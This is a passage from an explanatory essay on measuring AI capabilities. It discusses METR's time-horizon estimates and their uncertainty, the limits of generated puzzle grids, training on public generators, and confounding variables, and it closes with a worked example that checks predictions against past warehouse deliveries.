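By 2026 the strongest models could complete most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

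The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

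METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

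Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times those Google reports. However, the extrapolated horizons are estimates based on a different capability index, not measurements on METR's tasks, so the ratios reflect errors in the extrapolation as well as any real difference between benchmark tasks and office work. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

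METR's tasks are more realistic than the generated puzzles in a difficulty grid, but they offer less control over structure. A tester can vary the number of steps in a generated problem while holding everything else fixed, which isn't possible with a set of existing software projects. Even METR's tasks differ considerably from ordinary work, though, and puzzles probably differ more.

### Training on the generator

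A model can't solve new problems by remembering their answers, but it may have practised on thousands of similar ones. Developers can train models on any public generator, and the generators in Reasoning Gym are meant for this purpose. A model trained on a generator could do better across the whole grid without improving at anything else.

Testers sometimes compare a model's results on published problems with its results on private ones from the same generator. A higher score on the published problems would suggest that the model had memorised them. But training on other problems from the generator would raise both scores equally, so the comparison can't detect it.

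Training on generated puzzles can also improve performance on other tasks. For example, models trained on ScaleLogic's puzzles improved on mathematics and general reasoning tests. Higher accuracy across the difficulty grid after training may therefore reflect some general improvement, but the size of the gain on the grid is a poor measure of how much the model has improved in general.

Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the models they tested can't generalise beyond the complexity of typical training examples, but they couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the full training data. A researcher could use their two versions of each graph, one written as a list of links and the other as statements, to test how far training transfers. They could train a copy of a model on the lists of links and compare it with the original model on both versions. If the trained copy did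 better only on links, it would have learned something specific to that format. If it also did better on statements, the researcher could then test it on real problems with similar structure, such as tracing which parts of a program depend on one another.

A buyer usually can't find out what a developer trained a model on, but can write a private generator with the same parameters and different wording and rules. If a model scores 90% on the public generator and 60% on the private one in the same cells, its public scores are a poor basis for predicting its accuracy on a third kind of task. The gap alone doesn't prove that the developer trained on the public generator, because the private problems may be harder.

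### What two axes leave out

A third variable can distort a grid by changing along with both axes. In the graphs of Rameshkumar and colleagues, every branch has to be about as long as the correct path, so a graph with B branches and a lookahead of L needs at least 1 + B × L points. Two branches with a lookahead of 100 require 201 points, as do eight branches with a lookahead of 25. They found that accuracy dropped at a smaller lookahead when there were more branches, but this would happen even if only the size of the graph mattered. Their grid therefore can't show whether branching makes a problem harder other than by making the graph larger. Adding irrelevant points to the smaller graphs, until every cell had graphs of the same size, would separate the effect of branching from the effect of graph size.

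Holding the third variable fixed removes this problem, but the grid then shows accuracy at only one value of that variable. For example, a model's per-step accuracy might be 99.5% without distractors and 98% with them, regardless of chain length.

| | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Distractors | 90% | 67% | 45% |

The 50% horizon is 34 steps with distractors, but a grid made without them would put it at about 138. If only the long tasks in someone's work contain distractors, accuracy will fall from 98% at 5 steps to 45% at 40, more steeply than in either row. Most of the extra fall comes from the distractors, but it would look like an effect of length.

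Adding a third axis with six values to a 6×6 grid makes 216 cells, or 10,800 problems at 50 per cell. A smaller check repeats only the four corners of the grid with the third variable at a new value, which adds 1,520 problems at 380 per corner. If accuracy changes a lot in any corner, predictions from the original grid won't hold for tasks with the new value. If it hardly changes, the third variable could still matter in the middle of the grid, so one or two cells near the 50% contour are worth adding.

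Some features of real work can't be turned into an axis of this kind. A generated problem contains all the rules and has one correct answer. In the warehouse example, a delivery record may be missing or wrong, and the model may have to notice this and ask someone. Adding more complete records to the chain wouldn't test whether the model can do that.

The company can test the prediction before relying on it. It could take 100 past deliveries with known outcomes, place each one in a grid cell, and compare the model's accuracy with the prediction. If the model gets 60 right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 50% to 69%. A prediction of 80% would then be too high for these deliveries, and the company should look for what else makes them difficult.
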